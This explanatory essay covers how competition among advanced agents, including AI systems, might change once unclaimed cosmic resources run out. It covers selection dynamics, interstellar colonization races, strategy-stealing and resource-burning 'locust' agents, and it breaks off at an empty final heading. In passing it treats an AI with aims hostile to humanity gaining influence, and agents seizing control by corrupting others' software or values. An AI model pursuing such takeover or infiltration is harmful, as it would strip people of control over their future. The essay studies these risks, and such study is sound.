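# How competition between advanced agents changes once unclaimed resources run out

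## What it means for unclaimed resources to run out

An agent that wants more land, energy or matter can take what nobody owns or get it from another agent. An agent here is anything that holds resources and acts on its own aims: a state, a firm, an AI system or a whole civilization. The frontier is the boundary beyond which usable resources have no owner, and it closes when every reachable resource worth having has one. Ecologists and economists have long studied this change on a small scale, in full habitats and settled farmland. Writers on the far future consider a larger version, in which the territory is star systems and the owners may be artificial minds. They ask which kinds of agent gain ground before closure, which gain ground after it, and how much the two differ.

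Suppose a region has 100 equal plots. Agents A and B hold 25 each, and the other 50 have no owner. A's territory grows by 2 percent a year and B's by 1 percent, and neither takes plots from the other. After about 45 years the region is full, and A holds 61 plots and B holds 39. B's territory has grown by more than half, but its share of the settled land has fallen from 50 percent to 39. Until then, each agent could expand just by reaching empty plots and making them usable. Now A can expand only into B's land, by seizing a plot, buying it, persuading B to give it up or gaining control of it from inside. To keep its 39 plots, B must be able to resist or refuse each of these. Either agent can also leave the border alone and get more out of the plots it already has.

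### The conditions for selection

Selection here means a change in the mix of types that occurs because some gain or keep more than others. According to Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, perhaps the most cited statement of its conditions comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal success), and parents' success correlates with that of their offspring (inheritance). These principles require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. They can also apply to molecules or whole populations as well as organisms.

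Lewontin deliberately left scarcity off his list of conditions for natural selection. Two strains of bacteria with more nutrient broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster, because its share of the population rises even though it deprives the other of nothing. Selection was likewise already acting on A and B while the region was half empty, and closure changes the kind of success that selection favors.

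Competition can also produce outcomes that nobody intended. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the spread of farming as an example. Farming produced more food per acre than foraging, so farming societies supported larger populations and tended to win fights with foragers over land. Foragers died, moved away or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Nobody was given a choice about the change, and most people would probably have declined it.

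The three principles are a good guide but an imperfect definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples. Some populations meet the conditions but don't change, because selection keeps several types in balance. Others change even though every type leaves the same average number of offspring, because one type breeds twice as fast. Inheritance is the awkward condition for territory, since an owner might hold land for a million years and never have offspring. But a looser kind of resemblance is enough. The land A acquires this century comes under A's aims and methods, and helps A acquire more in the next.

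### Shares and growth rates

The replicator equation puts this bookkeeping into symbols. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, set it out for a population of several types. Write xᵢ for the share of type i, rᵢ for that type's own growth rate, and r̄ for the average growth rate of all types, weighted by their shares. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

A type's share grows at the type's own growth rate minus the average rate. At the start of the example, A and B each have half the settled land, and the average rate is 1.5 percent. A grows half a percentage point faster than the average, so its share rises by a quarter of a percentage point a year. B grows half a point slower than the average, so it loses share at the same pace even though it is still gaining land.

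Once the region is full, total territory stops growing, so r̄ is zero. The equation simplifies to dxᵢ/dt = xᵢrᵢ, and the growth rates, weighted by share, must sum to zero. If A grows by 1 percent a year from its 61 plots, it gains 0.61 of a plot and B loses the same amount, a decline of about 1.6 percent for B. Shares were always zero-sum because they add up to one, but now territory is zero-sum too, so an agent can no longer gain land while losing share.

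Welfare need not be. Two owners can swap plots and both come out ahead, or fight over one and wreck it.

Once the region is full, A's growth rate also depends on which agents it competes with, whereas B had no effect on it when the region was half empty. Hofbauer and Sigmund's version of the equation allows for this because it derives growth rates from the payoffs of encounters between types. With two types, one may take over, the two may settle into a stable mixture, or whichever starts far enough ahead may win. With three, there can be a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each type beats one rival and loses to the other. In that case, "the most competitive agent" may have meaning only relative to a particular set of opponents.

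The equation treats shares as continuous quantities, which suits very large populations or averages over many cases. This is less suitable for a region with few owners, where a single chance event could decide the outcome. The equation also keeps any type whose share is zero at zero, so new types of agent have to come from outside it, by accident or design.

After closure a share can change in five main ways:

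- Force, which means taking territory against the owner's resistance or by threatening to.
- Persuasion, or changing what an owner believes or wants through communication that the owner knowingly receives.
- Infiltration, or gaining control from inside by placing or altering agents, code or institutions without the owner's knowledge.
- Saving and trade, in which a patient agent builds up wealth and buys territory from willing sellers.
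- Better internal use. This leaves the map as it was but raises an owner's share of total output, and the extra output can pay for any of the other four.

A can also gain through persuasion without taking any plots. If A convinces B to want what A wants, B still holds its 39 plots, but all 100 now serve A's aims.

### Values and strategies

That case shows why the "types" need to be specified. Values are what an agent ultimately wants, and strategies are what it does to get it. In a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrated the difference with parents who hire a security guard to watch over their children. The guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it, so even parents who are hopeless at fighting can be well defended.

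Selection can therefore eliminate weaker strategies without changing the mix of values. If B studies A's faster ships and builds the same ones, fast ships replace slow ones throughout the region, but B's aims stay the same. The literature calls this strategy-stealing, which means copying a rival's most competitive behavior while keeping one's own values. Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian competing with an agent that wants only to make paperclips. The two can behave identically until the end, when one turns its resources into happiness and the other into paperclips. If every agent could freely copy every strategy, all growth rates would be equal, and by the replicator equation the mix of values would not change.

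Competition selects for particular values only if they give an agent an advantage that rivals cannot copy without giving up what they care about. Carlsmith's main candidate is the "locust", an agent that wants only to expand and consume and has no further use for what it takes. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy, even to make paperclips, would refuse. Carlsmith also suggests less exotic advantages. Some values may be easier to persuade others of, and some agents may care little about value drift (the unplanned change of values across copies, successors or time) and so save the resources needed to prevent it. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* grants that almost any aim gives an agent some reason to expand, but argues that expansion still favors the values that most incline agents toward it.

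If competition selects only strategies, the winners can later stop competing and pursue what they originally wanted. But Assadi points out that if it selects values, a chance to stop and choose may come too late, because competition will already have changed the agents making the choice.

### Two hypotheses about closure

While unclaimed resources remain, an agent's growth rate is what it claims from empty territory, plus what it gains from other owners, minus what it loses to them. The claims from empty territory can far exceed the other two amounts, and faster agents claim more, as in the colonization model in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008). Once unclaimed resources run out, those claims drop to zero for everyone, and an agent's growth rate depends only on what it gains from other owners and loses to them.

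One hypothesis is that selection continues after unclaimed resources run out, but favors persuasion, infiltration and defense over speed. Defense matters because avoiding losses now counts for as much as making gains. Whether selection also favors force is less certain, because the value of force depends on the defense advantage, the factor by which a unit of resources used for defense outweighs a unit used for attack. If that factor is large, a condition called defense dominance, conquest uses more resources than it gains. Persuasion and infiltration would then become more valuable, because an ambitious agent could get around strong defenses by talking to the owner or corrupting the owner's software.

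The rival hypothesis is that selection nearly stops, because owners keep what they hold. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary from Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI, states it most clearly. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could in principle hold them indefinitely. Some systems might be sold or given away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. In the equation, every growth rate would be close to zero, and the shares at closure, 61 and 39 in the example, would stay roughly the same forever.

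Assadi offers a partial precedent. Distance protected foragers on remote islands, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, as a strong defense would. They kept their way of life until ships improved enough for farmers to reach them. The precedent supports the hypothesis but also shows that it depends on the protection lasting. Assadi doubts that anyone can yet tell whether the ultimate balance of technology favors defense. Opinions on space warfare differ widely. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of defense dominance at about 80 percent, while Carlsmith expressed surprise at how confident people are about it.

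Even tiny differences in growth also matter over long periods. Suppose A's growth rate exceeds B's by a thousandth of one percent a year, too little to notice. If the gap persisted for a million years, the ratio of A's territory to B's would grow about 22,000-fold, and B's 39 plots would shrink to less than a hundredth of one. A real gap might close or reverse long before that. Still, the rival hypothesis holds only if losses through every route by which territory can change hands are close to nil or unrelated to what kind of agent the owner is. Excellent protection against missiles blocks only one of those routes. A world government or a strong agreement among many powers could also hold shares steady. Assadi treats these two and defensive advantage as the three conditions that might keep competition from deciding the future.

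### Why advanced agents are a special case

No owner has been able to keep its holdings and aims fixed indefinitely, because rulers die, their heirs disagree with them, and instructions lose detail as they are passed on. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that such limits on control have caused much of the change in human affairs and that advanced technology could remove them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) gives the fullest account of how. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Lock-in means a point after which the range of values that powerful agents may come to hold is much smaller and stays so.

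Three abilities set these agents apart. They can copy themselves exactly, so an owner need not pass its resources to an heir with different wishes. They can plan very far ahead, so an agent that sees unclaimed resources running out can race for territory now, fortify it, and put off its real aims until it is safe. They can also check copies for errors. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how digital error correction preserves the stored record of an agent's values, backups in many places guard against accidents, and a fresh copy of the original can review its long-running descendants' decisions. The paper covers what such agents could do and leaves open whether they would.

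The same abilities affect Lewontin's conditions in opposing ways. Error-checking weakens selection by removing variation. Copying makes inheritance almost perfect, which strengthens selection wherever variation remains, because a design that is good at taking territory can multiply at once. Assadi expects digital minds to evolve quickly under uncontrolled competition because they are easy to copy and modify.

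Checking doesn't catch everything, either. An agent has to learn in order to act, and learning may change what it wants. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that many copies with slightly different histories judge each hard question separately and that the majority decide. This vote cancels random drift. It offers less protection against an argument or piece of hostile code that affects most of the copies in the same way, which is more likely when the copies are more alike.

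## How a race for unclaimed resources rewards speed

While territory is still free, the agents that reach it first get it, and a long enough race may change what kind of agent remains at the front. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, analyzed this race for settlers spreading between the stars. Astronomers had long disagreed about whether advanced civilizations would fill every niche they could reach or outgrow expansion. Hanson, an economist, argued that whatever most settlers want, if they compete freely for long enough, the ones at the edge will be those whose behavior moved them outward fastest.

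### From one oasis to the next

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars, that hold the useful resources. A colony spreads by sending out seeds, craft that can each start another colony. A seed that lands at an empty oasis turns the local material into a growing economy. Eventually the new colony spends its wealth on launching more seeds. Many of these break down or hit dust on the way, and the survivors start the cycle again.

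Three quantities determine how many seeds get through. R is the wealth the colony can spend on seeds after paying for a launch site, and it rises the longer the colony stays. C is the cost of each seed. A measures losses in flight: it is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive on average. The colony can afford R/C seeds and one in every A arrives, so the number that reach the next region is

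G = R / (C × A)

This is generational growth. When G is 2 and empty oases are plentiful, the number of colonies doubles every generation.

A generation lasts for a time T, made up of the stay at the oasis and the flight to the next one. If seeds fly a distance x, the line of colonies advances at an average speed of x/T. The colonists at the leading edge are the ones whose choices solve this problem:

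maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

The condition is needed because a lineage with G below 1 shrinks and dies out. Colonists choose how long to stay, how far and how fast to fly, and how sturdy to make the seeds. A longer stay lets them make more seeds but delays the launch. Longer flights mean fewer stops but lose more seeds.

Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those still working fail every 10 light-years. A colony that launches 1,024 seeds can then expect one to get 100 light-years, because 1,024 halved ten times is 1. Here are three possible stays for a colony whose growth slows after 400 years:

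| Stay at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance one seed survives | Time in flight | Average speed (percent of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 16 | 40 light-years | 80 years | 14.3 |
| 400 years | 1,024 | 100 light-years | 200 years | 16.7 |
| 600 years | 4,096 | 120 light-years | 240 years | 14.3 |

Leaving after 200 years gives up a period of fast growth that would have supported a much longer flight. Staying for 600 years adds two centuries to the generation but only 20 light-years to the flight. Hanson proves more generally that if seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, colonists at the leading edge don't launch until growth at their oasis has begun to slow, so the fastest expansion includes long stops.

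### Why one seed survives

Suppose the colonists who stay 400 years send their 1,024 seeds only 90 light-years so that more survive. Two survive on average, so the lineage doubles every generation, but its average speed falls to 15.5 percent of light speed. A rival lineage that flies the full 100 light-years pulls ahead and reaches the empty oases first. Colonists can always trade extra survivors for speed by flying farther or leaving sooner, so a front with G above 1 is unstable because a faster lineage can outrun it. At a stable front G is exactly 1, and on average one of the seeds launched from each oasis survives to found a new colony.

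In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a shorter account for general readers, Hanson compares this with plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds for each one that grows up and reproduces. The causes can differ, though. Many seeds in a full meadow fail because other plants have taken the ground. At the leading edge there is plenty of room, but seeds die on the long, dangerous flights that let their lineages outrun more cautious ones.

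Because losses are so heavy, a colony gains a lot from sturdier seeds. If a seed is twice as penetrating, meaning that it fails half as often per light-year, the number needed for one survivor falls to its square root. In the example, 32 of these seeds could replace 1,024 ordinary ones over 100 light-years, so a colony could spend up to 32 times as many resources on each. The advantage grows with the losses. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are twice as penetrating again.

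By the same arithmetic, spending on anything besides the race slows a colony's expansion. A colony that kept half its wealth for other purposes could launch 512 seeds and fly 90 light-years, which would reduce its average speed by about 7 percent. Over 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, its descendants would arrive some 44,000 years after those of a colony that spent everything on seeds. Hanson therefore expects life at the front to be hard despite the most advanced technology possible, with colonies that use up an oasis quickly and care little about what they leave there.

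### What the model depends on

Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. Enforcement looks especially hard against seeds traveling at a large fraction of light speed. If owners could reserve oases in advance, a slow agent would keep its share no matter when it arrived.

One actor might also decide the race before any seeds leave. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post on space governance, describes how an actor could gain control of the Sun's energy by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, and then stop others from launching. The post estimates that events on Earth will determine about 70 percent of the long-term future and competition within the Solar System about 30 percent, with the interstellar race contributing almost nothing. These percentages are subjective guesses, but Hanson's assumption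 does not account for the possibility that one actor blocks everyone else's launches.

The colonists must also differ in what they want, or be able to change, and be free to act on it. Hanson imagines a central government that gives every colonist the same personality and prevents any variation for a million years. If that personality favored slow expansion, the colonists would expand slowly. A government may have only a short time to impose such control. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who breaks the rules. Once its progress slows, it can no longer catch colonists who are far enough ahead and moving fast enough.

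The process also depends on speed being inherited. If the descendants of fast colonists were no faster than anyone else's, each generation would start the race afresh. Many generations are needed because small differences in speed take time to separate one lineage from another. After only a few, the front would still consist largely of whatever types first set out.

Finally, technology must have stopped improving and be available to nearly everyone, or a latecomer with better ships could overtake the leaders. Hanson acknowledges that in recent times people well behind a frontier have competed effectively with people on it. He attributes this to economies of scale, and assumes that distant oases would gain little from working together.

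Even if all these assumptions hold, the race selects for a pattern of behavior. Hanson uses "personality" to cover goals, plans and strategies, so the model doesn't separate values from strategies. An agent with other aims could therefore do just as well by copying the successful strategy ("strategy-stealing"), as Carl Shulman has argued in reply to Hanson.

Hanson estimates at least a 5 percent chance that the whole package will describe 5 percent or more of humanity's descendants a million years from now. That would be impressive for a forecast over such a period, but it leaves up to a 95 percent chance that the package will describe fewer than 5 percent of them.

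### Straight to distant galaxies

Hanson's model has many generations because its seeds make short flights. The 2008 chapter explicitly assumes that no seed can make a fast and reliable voyage of a million light-years. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that probes could go thousands of times farther without stopping.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with machines that take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors power the mining of material for more, so the work accelerates and takes about 31 years. Electromagnetic guns or lasers then launch the probes. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from local material, which they assume weighs 30 grams. Most of the rest of the probe's mass is rocket fuel for slowing down at its destination.

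They calculate that probes with nuclear fission rockets, launched at half the speed of light, could reach about 116 million galaxies. Probes with antimatter rockets, launched at 99 percent of light speed, could reach about 4.1 billion. The fleet that needs the most energy uses fusion rockets, and launching it would take all the swarm's power for six hours. With a much more cautious design, a 500-ton replicator, the same launches would take about 11,000 years, which is still very short compared with the journeys.

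When a replicator arrives, it builds another swarm of collectors and sends probes to nearly every star in its galaxy at about the same time, so two or three generations of replicators can claim almost every reachable star.

Much of the difference from Hanson comes from A, the losses in flight. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, losses also grow exponentially with distance, but very slowly, because intergalactic space contains so little dust. They calculate that even for the farthest galaxies, about 31 probes launched at 99 percent of light speed are enough for one to arrive. Stopping on the way would then save few probes and add a lot of time. In Hanson's notation, the home system would have a G in the billions, so the condition that G be at least 1 would no longer limit anyone's speed.

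The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dangerous dust, so ten times as much dust would turn the 31 probes for each of the farthest galaxies into roughly 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg list dust among their most vulnerable assumptions. They say a tenfold increase in large particles would make it difficult to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Shorter flights with more stops would then look better. Dust is much thicker inside galaxies, but distances there are far shorter and probes can fly more slowly.

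### Why the number of generations matters

The effect of selection compounds over generations. Suppose 1 percent of colonies belong to a type that founds 10 percent more new colonies per generation than the others. After three generations, that type's share is 1.3 percent, and after a hundred it is over 99 percent. Crossing the Milky Way in flights of 100 light-years, as in the earlier example, would take about a thousand generations.

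Armstrong and Sandberg therefore conclude that direct launches give settlers far less opportunity to evolve toward the rapid and wasteful expansion Hanson describes. In the extreme case, at most two steps separate the original culture from any of its descendants. A civilization could keep its colonies' motives much the same and control the whole project more easily from the center. If it cared about leaving resources for later, its colonies probably would too.

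But speed can still decide who gets what. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that the 2013 plan was meant to show that settlement on this scale is possible, and that rivals in a race might act differently. Suppose two groups start from the same place at the same time, and each can see what the other is doing. The group with more resources can aim at all the same targets and use its surplus to make its probes faster. It then reaches every target first, until both groups' probes travel at the highest speed they can survive.

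This is severe selection in a single generation, and it favors whichever group was richer at launch, regardless of its values. It can also act only on the groups that existed at the start. Over a thousand generations, new types would have time to appear and small advantages would have time to build up.

Racing may give groups a reason to make some stops along the way. In an example from Sandberg, one group spends 80 percent of a solar system's resources on reaching a target 200 light-years away, and arrives in 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but can arrive in 214 if it first settles nearby systems and pools their resources for a final dash. It wins if it gathers resources for between 7 and 40 years. The richer group could do the same. Over intergalactic distances, the expansion of the universe gradually slows probes, so those launched at half the speed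 of light could get 86 percent farther by stopping every billion years to accelerate again. These stops add generations, but far fewer than a thousand.

Near the speed of light, each further gain in speed takes a great deal of energy. A probe needs about three and a half times as much energy to travel at 99.9 percent of light speed as at 99 percent. Yet over a million light-years the faster probe arrives about 9,000 years earlier, so a racer might willingly use the extra energy. Sandberg finds that the fastest feasible expansion needs very few resources compared with those in the space it reaches. The main exception is a race in which both sides have reached the speed limit and keep launching extra probes, each for a small added chance of winning. Hanson doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources the race would consume, so a race that strongly favors speed might still leave most of them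 intact.

*[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization*, a response to the 2013 plan, points out that Armstrong and Sandberg's probes do nothing for most of the journey. It proposes a probe that gathers material and copies itself in flight, which would restore a long series of generations even on direct flights. The copies could spread out and reach a whole galaxy at once. Even if the probe left 10,000 years after a rival, its copies could claim most of a large galaxy while the rival was still sending out a second round of probes. The probe could also carry a society that kept improving its own design, and the fastest of these societies would get the first choice of resources.

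Commenters objected that a probe would have to bring everything it collected up to its own speed, which takes a huge amount of energy. The post's author agreed about the energy and replied that if probes had to slow down to refuel, they would compete mainly to make as few stops as possible, which would keep the number of generations low.

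## Whether agents with other aims can keep pace in the race

Hanson's colonists at the edge of settlement act as if only speed mattered to them. They may care about nothing else, or they may be postponing other goals. Carl Shulman, who writes about the far future and AI, took up this question in a 2012 blog post, imagining two neighboring civilizations that start spreading through an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts, whose name the literature uses for such agents in general, want only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would claim almost as much territory, because they can expand first and enjoy the results later.

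### The weight of a set of values

A probe that founds colonies already has to carry a lot of information, including an AI program, star maps and a library of technology. Shulman suggests that instructions for what to do after the race might add a billionth to that information. The engine, fuel, shielding and machinery could weigh many times more than the data storage, so the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-year behind the Locusts, a distance light covers in under four days. Uneven distances between stars and collisions with debris would make far more difference.

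These figures are illustrations, but the argument can hold even if they are far off. If the penalty were a millionth, the Eudaimonians would be 10,000 light-years behind at the end, a tenth of the width of the Milky Way. The probe could also carry less, for example only a command to obey later orders that travel behind the frontier.

The argument depends on the race ending. Suppose the Eudaimonians start 10 light-years ahead in some direction but expand a trillionth more slowly than the Locusts. The Locusts would then need 10 trillion light-years to catch up. If unclaimed galaxies went on forever, the Locusts would eventually pass the Eudaimonians, spread out and enclose them, and take nearly everything beyond. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, and Shulman puts the limit at a few billion light-years.

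### Patience

The Eudaimonians need few resources to carry instructions for their own aims, but acting on those instructions early would slow them down, so they have to live like Locusts at first. Each new colony builds and launches probes, then supports the front, for example by powering launch lasers. It turns to its own aims only when it has fallen too far behind for its help to matter.

In a comment on the post, Hanson agreed that a group with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of whatever resources the race leaves unburned, but added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another comment pointed out that a designer can program self-control into a probe, which is a different problem from finding a person who has it. That is a good answer to Hanson's concern if the program keeps its aims for billions of years.

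Someone also has to want the probes to carry instructions for anything beyond replication. One commenter doubted that anyone would include a payload that gives the builder nothing, when plain replicators are easier to make. The reply was that the first launches need huge resources, and it would be hard to rally people behind pure replicators. Probes with a further purpose could offer their backers defense, scientific information or things they value.

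### Aims that cannot wait

Jim Buhler, who proposed the Grabby Values Selection Thesis, considers Shulman's argument a good reason to expect little selection among many values. But he thinks the argument is weaker for agents that want to prevent something. Suppose two groups both want to fill the stars with pleasure, but only one objects to suffering. If careless expansion causes some suffering along with the pleasure, only the group that objects has a reason to slow down.

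This group can put off designing happy minds until after the race, but not preventing suffering that the race itself might cause, perhaps in the software that runs the colonizing machines. It also has more to lose from a war with another civilization, or from someone corrupting its values, so it would want to prepare for both before it expands, while the indifferent group is already launching.

How much territory a group loses through such a delay depends on how far away its rival starts. Suppose two civilizations start a million light-years apart, expand at nearly the speed of light, and one of them spends an extra thousand years preparing. The border where they meet moves by about 500 light-years. If both groups start from the same planet and fly equally fast, the late one could arrive second everywhere. This fits Buhler's view that selection within a civilization matters far more than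 selection between civilizations, unless values become locked in early and selection within the civilization stops.

How far agents with other aims fall behind also depends on how many routes lead to advanced technology. A commenter on Buhler's work compared the problem to climbing a mountain. A group that rejects a harmful path loses little if many others reach the summit, but if the only path requires suffering, the group must accept it or be overtaken. Buhler calls the basic thesis trivially true but is very unsure how strong the effect is.

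### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano (2019), an AI safety researcher, stated the general principle behind Shulman's argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. In his example, an AI with aims hostile to human ones controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99 percent. Jessica Taylor had argued that humans should then end up with 99 percent of the influence over the future. Her reasoning treats the humans as 99 separate groups, each of which holds 1 percent of the resources and matches the AI in skill. No group is then any worse placed than the AI, so all 100 parties can expect equal influence.

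The argument works only if, for every strategy the AI could use, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible influence". This is influence that its holder can later use for any purpose, as the Eudaimonians do with their galaxies.

The name comes from a mathematical proof about two-player games, such as tic-tac-toe, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no such strategy.

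Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments and listed ways it could fail. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and decision theory, objected that people can't copy a strategy too complex for them to understand. They also disagreed about what would happen if people cared less than an AI about the distant future. Christiano thought the AI would gain a one-time advantage but the copying would otherwise work as before. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humans of much of what the future might hold.

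Taylor's argument also assumes a unit-sum game, where the total is fixed, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In later comments, Wei Dai gave an example of what can happen without that condition. Two players, A and B, compete for a prize worth 3 to the winner. A values a win by B at 2, but B values a win by A at 0, and if both lose, both get 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B gets the same three options. If B also passes, each has an even chance of winning.

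B would press the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders at once, although both players have the same button. A loses because, unlike B, it would rather see its opponent win than risk ruin.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that competition over the distant future is mostly unit-sum for those who care mainly about long-run resources, if they can make AI systems pursue their aims. Greenblatt allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. Wei Dai answered that colonization may be a much larger exception, because the racers can burn the resources they are competing for.

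### Waste that bargaining can prevent

In the 2025 talk, Carlsmith separates two problems that burning resources to keep up in a race can cause. One is that the race can leave everyone worse off than they could have been. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer might each burn half their stars to keep up with the other, though both would prefer to slow down together and save those stars. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this case, because no participant wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

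The other problem is that strategy-stealing can fail, because some agents can't or won't copy a rival's strategy. The locust, for example, is willing to burn the stars and so has no reason to bargain. Carlsmith also mentions milder failures, in which agents are at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie or steal, have fragile humans to protect, or stop to consider whether a plan is wrong while their rivals go ahead.

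A small model by Wei Dai, from the exchange with Greenblatt, shows how large the waste could be. Players A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They burn amounts c_A and c_B of what they own, and each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to its spending. A ends up with

U_A = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B)

The first term is what A has left of the old galaxy, and the second is what it wins of the new one. Burning a little more costs A exactly that amount, and raises its winnings at a rate of c_B / (c_A + c_B)². A should stop when this rate falls to 1. B faces the same choice, so both burn the same amount c, and the condition becomes

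c / (2c)² = 1 / (4c) = 1, so c = 0.25

Each player burns half of what it owned. They divide the new galaxy equally and end up with 0.75 of a galaxy each. Together they have burned half a galaxy, a quarter of the two-galaxy total. If both had burned almost nothing, they would have divided the new galaxy in the same way and kept about 1 each.

That would be a good deal, but each player would be tempted to break it. If B keeps to the deal and spends only 0.01, A does best by spending 0.09. A then wins 90 percent of the new galaxy and ends up with 1.31, while B has 0.59, so the players need some way to monitor or enforce the deal.

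Now suppose B is a locust and cares only about its share of the new galaxy. It burns everything it has, and A's best reply is to burn about 0.21.

| Case | A burns | B burns | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep a bargain | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A breaks the bargain | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| Both race | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B is a locust | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

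The locust wins 71 percent of the new galaxy, but A still has part of the old one, so A holds about 45 percent of everything that remains. The locust's advantage is modest if the race ends there.

The locust's advantage grows if more galaxies lie ahead. If A plans only one galaxy at a time while the locust keeps burning everything behind it, the locust's share of each new galaxy rises from 71 percent to 84 percent and then 92 percent. A could hold its share of the front at half by burning everything too, stopping only when one galaxy was left to win. It would then finish with 0.59 of a galaxy, no matter how many it had passed through, because it would have burned all the others. In this model, following Shulman's advice to race first keeps A level with the locust until the last galaxy but leaves A very little to enjoy.

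### How much speed a galaxy can buy

That bleak result depends on the strong assumption that only the ratio of the resources the two players burn matters. Under Wei Dai's formula, a player can therefore always win more by burning more than its rival. Greenblatt doubted this, thinking that a very small fraction of an agent's resources could launch an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed. If so, a locust that burned more would gain almost no extra territory. For example, if a thousandth of a galaxy were enough to launch the fastest useful fleet, each player would burn that much, and the race would use up 0.1% of the two galaxies. Greenblatt presented this as a current best guess and had not studied the question closely.

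Wei Dai first argued that rivals would have to burn nearly everything to outpace each other, because the energy needed rises so steeply near the speed of light. Another participant drew the opposite conclusion from the same physics, because once probes are close enough to the speed of light, going even closer saves hardly any time. Most of the reachable matter also lies between the starting point and the farthest galaxies. By the time settlers have stopped and begun to harvest it, the front of the expansion is already far away, and the energy they collect can't help it much.

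Wei Dai accepted that the argument from speed was inconclusive and suggested that racers could instead send more ships, including warships to escort the colonists. The middle colonies would also have targets of their own if probes could fly only about ten times the usual distance between neighboring galaxies and settlers could quickly turn a star's mass into energy, perhaps with small black holes. Sandberg had also identified extra probes as the main way a race could use a lot of resources.

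One participant in the exchange at first thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources, but lowered that probability to about 30 percent after looking into it. The estimate fell because extra speed brings sharply diminishing returns, faster probes need better shielding, and a star's long-term energy is hard to use up quickly. Hanson's papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth of the resources. The participant still thought that fleets sent to fight over each new system might cause heavy waste, and saw no strong argument either way.

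The case that agents with other aims can keep pace is fairly strong if speed decides who gets what, because everyone soon reaches nearly the same speed. It is weaker if the number of ships decides, because an agent willing to burn its stars can send more ships than one that wants to keep them. Carlsmith concedes that such an agent, the "locust", is a somewhat rigged example, chosen because it wants the very thing other agents would bargain to avoid. Greenblatt thinks strongly locust-like values are unlikely. But Carlsmith expects competition to push agents toward valuing growth for its own sake, so locusts might emerge even if nobody set out to build them.

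### When no second galaxy is left

In Wei Dai's model, the players burn resources only because there is something to win. If the prize is worth V galaxies instead of one, the same calculation gives

c = V / 4

Each player burns 0.025 when a tenth of a galaxy is left to win, and nothing when none is left. A locust might go on consuming its own territory, but this would no longer increase its share. Shulman similarly argues that the Eudaimonians have no reason to burn the last places they settle. They could cut back well before that, because a colony founded late in the race has few descendants, and a small gain in speed then wins little new territory.

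All this assumes that owners keep what they have settled. If an agent can spend resources to take land from its neighbor, V includes the land at risk and stays above zero after the frontier closes. Suppose A and B each own half a galaxy and a tenth of each agent's land is open to attack, so that V is 0.1. If the same formula applies, each uses up 0.025, for a total of half the value of the disputed land, and the border does not move.

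## How and when the supply of unclaimed resources ends

In space, unclaimed resources would run out in one region after another, rather than all at once when someone takes the last plot or the last galaxy, as in the examples so far. Colonists at the leading edge could still have empty stars ahead of them while those a few thousand light-years behind competed for whatever was left. Most agents would therefore have no unclaimed resources nearby long before someone claimed the last reachable galaxy.

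### Crowding behind the front

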